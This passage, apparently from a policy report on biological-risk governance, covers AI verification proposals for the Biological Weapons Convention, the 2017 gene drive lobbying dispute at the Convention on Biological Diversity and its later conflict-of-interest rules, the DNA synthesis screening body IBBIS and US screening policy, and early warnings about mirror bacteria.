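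AI has also entered the talks as a possible remedy. In 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system "that everyone can trust" to verify compliance with the Convention, and in December the United States held a side event on the idea, which its senior arms control official attended. Guthrie had already asked in his reports whether a shared system trained on governments' classified information could leak it, and whether a state would accept an accusation from a system whose reasoning nobody could follow. This advice was useful because it was practical and specific, needed no secret knowledge, and reached delegates before the side event.

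The pace of AI also gives the dispute over temporary working groups practical consequences. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025. Developers had released several newer generations of models by the end of that year, and the trial was published the following February. A review conference that considers science every five years would have missed all of this. A standing committee could have told delegates in an annual report what the trial tested, which models it left out and how far to trust the companies' own assessments. For that, the committee would need specialists in both AI and laboratory biology, and under the August text it would probably have to find them through a temporary group.

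## Gene drives and the expert groups of the Convention on Biological Diversity

The Convention on Biological Diversity can already appoint a group of specialists to examine a new area of biology, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating over whether to do the same. In 2017 the Biodiversity Convention's expert group on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things for new purposes, became the subject of a public dispute about gene drives. The dispute was over who was helping the group's members and who was paying for the help.

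A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. At the usual rate, a new gene that gives no advantage tends to stay rare. A drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Almost all the offspring can then inherit the drive, which lets it spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against invasive rodents and the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, but *Harnessing gene drive* (2017), a review by researchers in the field, warned that small groups of scientists might now be able to alter entire wild populations on their own. In 2017, according to VICE, drives had worked only in laboratory yeast, fruit flies and mosquitoes. By November 2026 the news site SciDev.Net, in *Malaria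 control* (2026), described the research as "nearing Africa".

### From an online forum to a treaty decision

The biodiversity convention came into force in 1993 and has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). A conference of all the parties normally meets every two years to take the main decisions. Between conferences, an ad hoc technical expert group can study a question for a limited time. Under the rules in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Operations of the Convention*, the executive secretary picks the group's members from nominations, in consultation with the bureau (a small committee of national delegates) of the Convention's scientific advisory body. The group reports to the advisory body, where every party has a seat, and that body prepares recommendations for the conference.

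In 2017 the expert group on synthetic biology could also draw on an open online forum, which ran from July to September. The group met in Montreal in the first week of December. A scientist who posted in the forum had no vote or formal standing, but a persuasive post could influence the group's report and, through it, the text that governments later negotiated.

Both sides had reason to take the forum seriously. When the parties met in Cancún in December 2016, 170 organisations called for a moratorium on developing, testing and releasing gene drives. A campaign paper from that time, Community Alliance for Global Justice's *CBD COP 13 Gene Drive Moratorium Briefing*, raised the possibility of armies using drives as weapons or to suppress food harvests. The parties rejected the moratorium, but its supporters were likely to try again at the next conference, in Egypt in November 2018.

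### The Gene Drive Files

On 4 December 2017, a day before the expert group met, campaigners published over 1,200 emails that they called the Gene Drive Files. Most came from North Carolina State University, which had released them on 27 October in response to a public-records request by Edward Hammond and Third World Network. Hammond, a biosafety activist, had previously resigned from the expert group. Other files came from Texas A&M University and from a Canadian request by ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies. Friends of the Earth's *Military Revealed as Top Funder of Gene Drives*, the campaigners' joint press release, gives these details.

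Many of the emails concerned Emerging Ag, a Canadian public affairs consultancy. Its founder had worked for CropLife International, which lobbies for pesticide and biotechnology companies. Latham (2017), in *Gates Foundation hired PR firm to manipulate UN over gene drives*, quoted the messages at length. In one, Stephanie James of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a US charity that supports medical research, introduced Isabelle Coche of Emerging Ag to researchers. James wrote that Coche wanted "a few good scientists" and would explain what was needed to "fight back against gene drive moratorium proponents". GeneWatch (2018) dated this email to 28 March 2017. On 30 May a manager at Island Conservation, a charity that hopes to use drives against invasive rodents, urged academics to seek nomination to the forum, to balance a discussion that might otherwise lean towards a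 moratorium.

A member of Coche's team offered recruits regular summaries of the discussion once they had joined. He would point out "topics and posts you may wish to address", and if a recruit lacked the expertise to answer a post, he could find somebody in the group who had it. Latham called these messages "instructions". The wording he quoted is closer to an offer of help, although regular offers could still determine which posts received an answer.

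Three members of the expert group worked with the coalition that Emerging Ag coordinated: Paul Freemont, a professor at Imperial College London; Todd Kuiken, who worked at North Carolina State University; and Robert Friedman, from the J. Craig Venter Institute. According to Latham, Kuiken's and Freemont's teams and institutions had received at least $99 million between them from the US military and US foundations to develop and test gene drives. Friends of the Earth put the total at over $100 million. The money went to research programmes, not to the men personally, but a university with a programme that large has a stake in whether governments permit the work.

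#### The money, the dates and the number of people

The campaigners reported that the Gates Foundation had paid Emerging Ag $1.6 million. *Scientists fight back against call for moratorium on gene-drive research* (2017), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a site sympathetic to biotechnology, gave the same figure and a term of three years. The date is more contentious. In *Is there really a covert manipulation of U.N. discussions* (2017), the science journalist Jon Cohen published Coche's account alongside the accusations. She told him that the foundation's contract began only in August 2017, and that Emerging Ag had started organising scientists well before then for another client, Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops gene drives in mosquitoes.

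If Coche was right, critics were wrong to present the "fight back" email as a description of the foundation's contract. James did not work for the Gates Foundation, and she wrote the email about five months before the contract began. But the foundation also funded Target Malaria, so the correction changes which budget paid for the recruiting more than it changes the source of the money. A senior programme officer at the foundation also sat on the coalition's coordination team. Target Malaria's other backers included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which granted it $17.5 million over four years (Good Ventures, *Target Malaria*).

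The foundation kept paying Emerging Ag after the controversy. The Gates Foundation's *Emerging Ag Inc* (2020) lists $2,551,154 for 36 months from May 2020, and its *Emerging Ag Inc* (2023) lists $3,239,644 for 35 months from June 2023. With the first contract, the total is about $7.4 million over nine years. The original aim, as Cohen quoted it, was to "increase awareness, understanding, and acceptance" of possible uses of gene drives. In the two later grants, the foundation dropped "acceptance" and added that the work would take place "within international policy forums". The foundation's website now discloses that it pays a consultancy to work on gene drives in places like the Convention.

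The number of recruits is less certain than the amount of money. Friends of the Earth counted "over 65 experts" that Emerging Ag recruited and coordinated, including a Gates Foundation official and an official of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Latham described a core of three expert group members and a further 65 scientists and officials. Both counts come from people who read the emails to expose the coalition. They cover those the firm enlisted, not all of whom necessarily posted.

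### Steering or taking part

The campaigners accused the coalition of trying to "game the system", in the words of Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth. Hammond accepted that businesses might consider Emerging Ag's work normal, but said that a back office sending out pointers on what to answer, and how, was "not the way this process works". Corporate Europe Observatory (2017) objected that the three expert group members had not declared their employers' financial interests. Nina Holland of the Observatory told Cohen that campaign groups were organised too but never had comparable resources.

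The people accused saw nothing improper. Kuiken said that anyone could apply to join the forum and that it made no sense to keep scientists out of a discussion of their own field. Coche said that many gene drive researchers had not been in touch with one another and that some had never heard of the Convention. "Everybody coordinates," she told Cohen. Friedman asked whether the 170 signatures for a moratorium had come about by "virgin birth". Nature took the researchers' side in an editorial, and The Guardian (Nigeria) reprinted an adapted version as *Gene-drive technology needs thorough scrutiny*. The editorial described the emails as "mostly mundane discussion" and warned that such attacks could discredit scientists' part in the UN talks. It also compared the release with the hacking of climate scientists' emails in 2009, a comparison that VICE called bizarre because Hammond had obtained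 his documents lawfully.

Kuiken gives a good reason for the researchers to have taken part, since they knew the subject and the forum would have been poorer without them. But this does not address Hammond's complaint, because a forum can be open to everyone while its readers don't know that some participants are working together. If ten scientists separately make the same objection to a moratorium, a reader may reasonably count ten independent judgements. If a consultancy suggested the objection to all ten, the objection is just as sound, but their agreement is much weaker evidence for it. Friedman's comparison with the moratorium campaign fails for the same reason. The 170 organisations had also coordinated, but everyone could see that they had, because they signed a single statement.

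The people who released the emails had their own commitments. Third World Network had endorsed the moratorium in 2016, and VICE warned readers not to treat it as an unbiased source. ETC Group also campaigned for a moratorium, and in a report on gene drives it thanked the CS Fund, the 11th Hour Project and four other funders for supporting its work on synthetic biology. The campaigners also chose when to publish, and their name for the technology, "genetic extinction technology", is not neutral. This makes the emails no less authentic, but it is a reason to read the messages themselves and to be wary of the campaigners' summaries, which linked James's "fight back" to a later contract.

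Nobody has shown that the coalition changed what the expert group wrote, and VICE found no proof that Emerging Ag had swayed official discussions. But Piet van der Meer, founder of the Public Research and Regulation Initiative, a second lobby group in the emails, claimed that its members' participation had made "quite an impact" on the Convention's meetings. He also described a "back up team" that assisted like-minded government and industry experts during talks. Lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate their effect, and Carpenter and Moss's caution about the Olney letter, that a person's belief in his own influence is not evidence of it, also applies here.

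Neither camp got what it wanted from the 2018 conference. The parties again declined to impose a moratorium, but they called for a precautionary approach and asked governments to consider releasing gene drive organisms only after case-by-case risk assessments. Shortly before the conference, supporters of the research had published an open letter, the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Research on gene drive technology can benefit conservation and public health* (2018), asking governments to reaffirm the importance of enabling research. The affair is therefore far from a proven case of agenda capture, in which a body comes to follow an adviser's or funder's priorities. It does include a clear case of undisclosed interests, the problem the parties could most easily address.

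### Decision 14/33

The same conference adopted the Convention's first decision on conflicts of interest in expert groups, as Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported. ETC Group (2020) later said that the emails had led to it. The timing is consistent with this, since civil society groups wrote to the executive secretary about conflicts of interest on the day they published the emails, and by July 2018 the secretariat was circulating a draft procedure in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Invitation to submit views on proposed procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts* (2018). In its later history of the procedure, the secretariat mentions only the committee that recommended it and the views submitted by parties and observers. The emails probably helped, but ETC Group had an interest in claiming credit.

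The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest* defines a conflict of interest as any current circumstance or interest that could lead a person to reasonably believe that an expert's objectivity is in question, or that somebody may gain an unfair advantage. It treats bias separately, so an expert who strongly holds a view but does not stand to gain from it personally may be biased without having a conflict.

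Every nominee must complete a form before the selection. It asks about:

- professional or other activities that others might consider a conflict;
- financial interests in the subject held by the nominee, the nominee's employer or the nominating organisation, including consulting, investments, patents and private-sector research support;
- anything else that could affect the nominee's independence, such as a former job.

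The secretariat reviews the forms and can ask for more information. The bureau then approves the members. If it rejects a nominee over a conflict of interest, it must give its reasons, and the nominee can respond before the final decision. A nominee who leaves substantial information off the form may be excluded.

On some subjects, nearly every qualified expert has a conflict of interest. In that case, the procedure allows the bureau to appoint experts with conflicts on three conditions. The interests in the group must balance one another, information about those interests must be available to the other members and to the public on request, and the experts must agree to be objective or step aside where they cannot. This rule is sensible for a young technology, because a group on gene drives would have trouble judging what the technique can do if none of its members had built one.

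Under these rules, Kuiken, Friedman and Freemont of the 2017 group would have had to state their employers' financial interests in gene drives, and probably their work with Emerging Ag. They might still have kept their seats, because the procedure says that employment at a public research institution does not in itself indicate a conflict, and the bureau could have relied on the exception for scarce expertise. The coalition's other recruits would not have had to declare anything, because the rules cover members of expert groups and not people who post in online forums. Third World Network had noticed this gap in the draft and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflict of interest policy and caution on gene drives*, argued at a 2018 side event for extending the rules to the forums. The parties left the forums out, so the rules do not cover the place where most of the coordination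 in the emails occurred.

The distinction between a conflict of interest and a bias also affects the two camps differently. A university scientist with a grant to build gene drives has an obvious financial interest to report. A campaigner who has opposed gene drives for ten years may have only a bias, although the campaigner's salary depends on donors who support that opposition. The form is broad enough to cover such a salary, since it includes questions about employers and any other interest, but nominees decide for themselves whether their own case counts.

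### The procedure in use

By April 2024 the secretariat had applied the procedure to seven ad hoc technical expert groups, one other technical group and, as an exception, four informal advisory bodies. Two of the seven expert groups worked on synthetic biology, one in 2019–2020 and one in 2023–2024. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report on the implementation of the procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts* (2024) describes at least four cases of potential conflict, none in a synthetic biology group.

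In two of the cases, nominees for a 2020 group on genetic sequence data declared interests that the secretariat judged potential conflicts, and they did not get seats. In another case, members of an advisory group withdrew from particular discussions and decisions in February 2024.

The remaining case, the closest to the 2017 dispute, arose in an expert group on risk assessment that met in 2023 and 2024 to prepare guidance on organisms with engineered gene drives. One nominee's form did not mention his affiliation with a research body that managed a project relevant to the group's work, but his nomination letter described it in detail, and he was appointed. A civil society organisation then asked the secretariat about him and received a copy of his form. With several others, it formally complained that he should have disclosed the affiliation, and asked for steps that might include his stepping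 aside. The group's chair spoke to both sides, and they reached an understanding on how to manage any conflict of interest. The secretariat's report does not name the expert or describe what they agreed.

The secretariat already had the information it needed in the nomination letter, but the question of a conflict came up only because outsiders asked. The procedure was still an improvement on 2017, when Hammond had to use freedom-of-information laws in another jurisdiction and wait for a university to release its staff's emails. This time a written request to the secretariat was enough, although someone still had to suspect a conflict first. The secretariat acknowledged that it has no way to check whether a declaration is complete or accurate, and that some nominations had arrived without a form. By comparison, the UN's scientific platform on biodiversity has a separate committee to evaluate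 its experts' forms.

The secretariat proposed modest changes: a space for the nominee's job title, a promise to step aside if a conflict is established, an online version of the form and a briefing for new members. None of these would have revealed the missing affiliation. In November 2024, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity's Cartagena Protocol, which covers modified organisms, met in Cali and adopted a further decision on the subject, *Procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest in expert groups* (2024).

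There is no evidence that disclosure changed who sat on the synthetic biology groups. The secretariat recorded no exclusions or withdrawals. This could mean that the nominees had no serious conflicts, that they did not report the ones they had, or that the people most likely to be refused never applied, perhaps because the rule deterred them. The procedure can keep people out, as it did with two nominees to the sequence data group, but that is a small number for more than five years.

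Disclosure changed what outsiders could learn, but only for a limited time. The secretariat does not publish the forms, and it destroys the information five years after an expert's work ends. It should therefore have destroyed the forms of the 2019–2020 synthetic biology group by the end of 2025. A researcher comparing that group's interests with its successor's would now need to find someone who requested copies before then.

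The 2023–2024 group scanned all of synthetic biology, not just gene drives, for developments that the parties should know about, and produced the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Prioritized list of trends and issues in synthetic biology* (2024). Its members' choice of topics could affect the agenda for years, so their interests are at least as relevant as those of a group answering a narrow question.

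By 2026 the parties were negotiating an action plan on synthetic biology. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) lists the plan among the subjects of the scientific body's meeting in Nairobi, which ended on 1 August. The secretariat's press release on the meeting, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026), reported "widespread consensus" on synthetic biology and several other subjects. Third World Network, however, wrote that major differences remained and that the draft was still "heavily bracketed", meaning full of wording the parties had not agreed on. Both accounts could be partly true, since delegates may agree on much of a subject and still bracket the sentences that matter most to them, but a reader of the press release alone would not have expected a hard negotiation to follow. The parties adopted decisions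 on synthetic biology and on risk assessment in Yerevan in October, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

Supporters of gene drive research now lobby these meetings openly, as the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research. The network's *Resources* page has position papers for both Nairobi and Yerevan, so delegates can compare what it wants with what individual scientists tell them. The contact address in its privacy notice belongs to Emerging Ag. After Nairobi, Third World Network complained that "commercial and vested interests" were still promoting unverified benefits of synthetic biology. The procedure in Decision 14/33 could not settle that complaint, because it exempts the delegates and observers who take part in the negotiations.

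## DNA synthesis screening: from a proposal to an organisation

In the disputes over biological weapons and gene drives, outside experts tried to influence bodies that governments had already created. But no international body had taken responsibility for orders of synthetic DNA, so an outside institute founded an organisation to take on that role.

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but the same service could supply genetic material from a dangerous virus. Screening is meant to prevent this. The company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. Software makes the comparison, and staff review doubtful cases. Some laboratories now own benchtop synthesisers,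 which make DNA on the spot, so the manufacturers of these machines have to build the check into them.

Almost 20 years ago, the journalist James Randerson ordered a sequence of smallpox DNA, as Korol (2025) recalls in *Where lab-made DNA is created — and barely policed*. The sequence was not a virus, but smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the purchase raised the question of what suppliers were checking. The companies were the first to respond. In 2009 five of them agreed on a common, voluntary screening protocol and formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They estimated that together they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

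*Voluntary Weapons Control* (2026), a commentary by Dirk van der Kley for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives two reasons why governments left screening to companies. The first is that states had limited interest in regulating technologies that could produce biological weapons, because such weapons had been ineffective on the battlefield. The second is that the Biological Weapons Convention concentrated on state-run facilities, whereas most of the relevant capacity now belongs to private companies and universities. The first reason is less convincing, because the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the Convention and evidently did not think the weapons useless. Even if its members had been eager to act, the Convention was badly suited to overseeing screening, because it binds states rather than companies and has no technical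 staff to maintain a list of dangerous sequences. WHO can advise governments on laboratory safety but cannot give orders to a DNA supplier.

### From a conference centre to a foundation

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, took up DNA synthesis through its broader work on catastrophic biological risk. With Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it held a three-day meeting of specialists from 13 countries at Wilton Park, a British conference centre for diplomacy. Besides DNA synthesis, NTI reported, the participants raised subjects including a "seal of approval" for responsible researchers and an international plan for responding to biological attacks. In an anonymous poll, almost all of them agreed that scientists, their institutions and non-governmental networks had a responsibility to reduce the risks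 of new technology. The organisers had chosen the participants, so the poll measured the opinions of specialists who already cared about the subject, not what governments would accept.

In 2020 NTI and the World Economic Forum published a joint report on the need for a global framework for screening DNA orders. NTI described the problem as largely economic. The price of DNA keeps falling while the cost of checking an order stays much the same, so screening becomes a heavier burden on the companies that do it voluntarily. NTI estimated at the time that about one order in five went unscreened.

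NTI's remedy was the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool that any supplier could use. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) describes the obstacles it faced, including cost, firms' existing commercial practices, the spread of suppliers across many countries, and benchtop machines. A consortium of specialists advised on the tool's design. According to NTI, the consortium's second annual meeting brought together people from industry, universities, philanthropy and international organisations. NTI did not list governments among the participants, but its staff separately briefed officials at a G7 working group meeting in Berlin.

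The tool also needed a permanent host organisation. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* recommended that an international organisation support oversight by governments and civil society, and announced that NTI was about to launch one. The report was openly recommending a role for NTI's own creation.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) launched on 15 February 2024 at an official side event of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political leaders and defence specialists. NTI had planned the launch for late 2022. IBBIS is based in Geneva. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it registered as an independent Swiss non-profit foundation in June 2024, with a launch grant of $3 million from the charity Founders Pledge. It has about ten staff.

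Both NTI and Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* call IBBIS an "international organization". Diplomats usually reserve this term for bodies that states create by agreement, such as WHO, but IBBIS is a private foundation with an international purpose. Devex's *New firm to fight biosecurity threats* reported more cautiously that IBBIS "claims to be" the first organisation of its kind, though the headline wrongly calls it a "firm", which suggests a business.

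### What IBBIS does

IBBIS released the Common Mechanism in May 2024 as open-source software. Anyone can inspect the code, so a supplier in one country can check how the program works without relying on a foreign company's description. According to IBBIS's entry in the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis*, major lists of tools for complying with government rules now include the software. Inclusion is a sign of acceptance, but it does not show how many orders the software screens.

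IBBIS also works on screening standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, has a standard on synthetic DNA that covers screening. Peresson (2025) described the standard as an overview with "few details" in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a set of slides for IBBIS. IBBIS has been drafting supplementary guidance for producers and holding international workshops to build consensus. It also runs a consortium on screening standards, which began consulting interested parties in January 2025.

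On 17 June 2026 ISO received a proposal for a new part of the standard on screening. It would cover customer checks, reporting, record-keeping, benchtop machines and the use of outside screening services (ISO, 2026), and would help producers apply the existing standard's section on screening. IBBIS had been working on the same gap for over a year, so its work may well have contributed, but ISO's notice does not mention IBBIS, and companies and regulators had their own reasons to want more detail. The proposal is at the first stage. The new part would create no legal obligations and prescribe no particular software, so IBBIS could not use it to make its own tool compulsory.

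IBBIS also controls access to some sensitive research data. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a study in *Science* on how well screening software handles AI-designed proteins, together with an improvement to the software. Publishing all the data might have helped someone with bad intentions, but keeping it secret would have prevented other scientists from checking the results. The researchers therefore entrusted the data to IBBIS, which considers who is asking and why before releasing any of it, and applies stricter conditions to more sensitive material.

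Universities and journals have long made decisions of this kind about their own work, but here a private foundation decides on behalf of researchers everywhere. An applicant from a country with few links to Western biosecurity institutes might find it harder to satisfy the reviewers. However, a national government, which is the likely alternative, might be even less open to foreigners.

### Piers Millett and a small field

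Piers Millett, who chaired the Oxford institute's 2017 side event in Geneva, is one of the few people who know both the biology and the diplomacy of biological weapons. He studied microbiology before taking a doctorate in international relations, and worked for the Biological Weapons Convention for more than a decade. EBRC's *Piers Millet*, a biography from a US engineering biology consortium, describes him as a former deputy head of the convention's support unit, while NTI describes him as a former acting head. He may have held both posts, since the unit is so small.

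The Future of Humanity Institute later hired him as its first international policy specialist on biotechnology, while he was also a consultant to WHO on research and development for public health emergencies. When NTI appointed him founding executive director of IBBIS, he was still a WHO consultant and a senior research fellow at Oxford. He was also a vice president of the iGEM Foundation, which runs an international competition in synthetic biology, and the director of a consultancy he had co-founded. He worked as a consultant to NTI until IBBIS became a separate legal entity.

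NTI published this list of jobs itself, and none of them is improper. Someone who has worked in a treaty secretariat knows what diplomats can agree to, and someone who works with young synthetic biologists knows which safeguards they will tolerate. But institutions that seek advice from one another may hear from the same person, and their agreement can then look more independent than it is. The same concern arose over the gene drive forum, but readers there could not see the coordination, whereas Millett's jobs are listed in his public biographies.

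Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building IBBIS's screening tool, joined Sentinel Bio, a US biosecurity funder, in November 2026 to run its programme on DNA. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote that Sentinel believed there was "not a single person in the world better suited" to the task. Alexanian co-signed the post, so this praise is not independent. They also wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody anywhere works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers, which is more useful evidence of the shortage of specialists.

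Her move took a leading developer away from an organisation of about ten people. The code is open, so others can maintain it, but only if they have the skill and funding.

The same overlap appears in NTI's events for decision-makers. Its exercise at the 2025 Munich Security Conference simulated a pandemic that extremists had caused with an engineered virus. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants. Two came from the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, and two others had held senior posts at NTI. The group also included two Chinese specialists and a German army microbiologist, so the participants were not all colleagues.

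### The WHO framework of 2022

WHO published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022. The framework covers much more than DNA orders, including laboratory accidents, the theft of dangerous material, and research that has a beneficial purpose but could be misused. It sets out principles and practical measures for governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and scientists, and leaves each country to adapt them. WHO consulted science academies, research funders and journal publishers, among others, while preparing the text, but published it under its own name, so a government that objects to a passage knows which organisation to hold responsible.

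WHO finished its framework 17 months before NTI launched IBBIS, but the two projects are not quite comparable, because WHO had to produce a document and NTI had to produce working software and an organisation to maintain it. The private model is faster once the organisation exists. IBBIS released its tool three months after the launch and can correct a fault as soon as its engineers find one, whereas WHO would need another round of consultation to revise its guidance substantially.

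WHO has the stronger claim to legitimacy because nearly every state is a member, and a government that dislikes its guidance can complain at the World Health Assembly, where all members have a vote. Wide membership does not guarantee a balanced process, though, because the rules for WHO's advisory groups vary so much.

States gave little consent in either case. No government had to sign the framework, which is guidance, and IBBIS released its software without a vote of governments. WHO at least has a general mandate from its members to advise on health, while IBBIS got its mandate from NTI, which had concluded that the work was needed.

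Uptake is harder to compare. One could in principle count the suppliers that use a screening program. But a government might follow WHO's advice by changing a law, the conditions of its research grants or the training of laboratory staff, and it might have made any of these changes without the framework.

NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science* describes IBBIS's activities as complementing those of WHO and the UN's disarmament office. A health ministry could use the framework to decide that DNA suppliers need oversight, and the suppliers could then use the Common Mechanism to screen orders.

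### Adoption and national rules in 2026

IBBIS maintains a global map of DNA suppliers. According to a copy of the map's description that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, it covers more than 700 companies in 81 countries, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and over 500 of them "need to screen orders to guarantee compliance" with local policy. Those policies include export controls and pathogen licences, so a company may have to check its orders simply to be sure that it is not shipping something that requires a permit, even if no law explicitly tells it to screen. The figure does not measure how many companies actually screen.

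Sentinel aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which would mean more than 560 of 700 companies. The industry consortium also announced a figure of 80 per cent when it began, but that referred to capacity, which five large firms could hold between them. Outsiders will find it hard to verify progress, because publishing every supplier's record would be a security risk.

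On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the suppliers. Recipients who violate the policy can lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

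The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of complying. A future president could revise the policy, and NIST can carry out its duties only if it has the money. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier in the American market.

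*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel initiatives. Hopkins expects American rules to spread through trade instead of diplomacy, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. Companies around the world might then start screening without any treaty, following a list that an American agency maintains and on which their own governments had no vote. Public control of the list in the United States would not settle whether it is legitimate in other countries.

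Hopkins also names regulatory capture as a risk. Major American synthesis companies support legislation for the whole market and have a commercial reason to, since they now compete with firms that skip the checks. Their support alone is not capture by the standard of Carpenter and Moss. The risk may be greater when the government writes the technical details. Hopkins recommends expanding the American industry that sells screening services, and those businesses would have a direct interest in which programs NIST approves and how strict its tests are.

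### To whom IBBIS answers

IBBIS describes itself in Peresson's slides as an independent initiative with a "multistakeholder approach". The slides list governments, the industry consortium, WHO, the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, ISO and EU institutions, among others. On its standards page, IBBIS says it seeks "international, inclusive and rigorous" standards and wants to strengthen emerging ones so that methods do not fragment.

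The list of partners shows whom IBBIS works with, but being on it does not give WHO or a government any power over the foundation's decisions. Swiss foundations have a board and a public supervisor, who checks whether a foundation uses its assets for its stated purpose, not whether its technical judgements are sound. Donors can constrain IBBIS by stopping their funding, and suppliers can do so by choosing another program, but a country with no money to give or DNA to sell would have much less leverage.

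The best defence of the arrangement is that IBBIS has little power to abuse. Users can alter its software, ISO's proposal does not favour any tool, and in the United States NIST will make the binding decisions. This defence is weaker in a country without an agency like NIST. If a small government wrote IBBIS's guidance into its regulations without specialists to review it, a private foundation would in effect be setting public rules. The government could avoid this by adopting the ISO standard instead, once there is one, because its national standards body could help draft it.

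NTI does not argue that private arrangements are enough. In the foreword to the report on the 2025 exercise, NTI's chief executive, Ernest Moniz, and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger wrote that bodies like the Biological Weapons Convention lack the necessary capabilities and agility. The report calls for "an official forum at the international level" for risks that arise where AI meets biology. Van der Kley wants governments, rather than companies, to run the systems that verify DNA customers, because companies lack the data that governments hold and treat customer information as commercially sensitive.

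A public body would also be less exposed to donors changing their minds. Monrad and colleagues wrote that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and that Sentinel would be prepared to give it lower priority if that happened. This is a sensible policy for a funder, but a supplier that relied on free, donor-supported software would still have orders to check.

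## Mirror life: how a scientists' warning reached international bodies

DNA screening deals with a product that companies already sell, whereas mirror life does not exist. Even so, WHO and expert advisers to UNESCO and the UN all took a public position on it within 15 months of a warning from outside scientists in December 2024.

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make some molecules of the opposite hand and hope to turn them into longer-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

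Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that infect bacteria also depend on those shapes. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of these defences and might spread through the environment like an invasive species with few predators. The scientists could not rule out widespread lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought nobody was likely to be able to make such an organism for at least a decade.

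### From a research proposal to a warning

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that chemists at Purdue University pointed out the basic danger in 1992, but biologists considered it too remote to worry about. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They chose mirror bacteria. The foundation paid for early work, and public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells and attended the meeting, later said there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room".

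Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had meanwhile been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks, and someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Esvelt had helped pioneer the CRISPR gene drive and then argued for limits on its use. In 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could reassure him.

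By late 2023 a larger group was asking specialists to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's survival. In early 2024 Relman visited Glass with James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," Glass said of their conversation.

A philanthropic funder raised the question, paid for some of the early work and had a staff member take part in the inquiry. But according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, neither the institute nor its staff received funding for the research.

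The group published its warning in *Science* on 12 December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. According to Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism*, the article had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, the first author, had shared the National Science Foundation's original grant.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria should not be allowed, and that funders should not support it, unless compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted controls on a few of the most sensitive precursors, but proposed no new limits on making mirror molecules for medicine or research.

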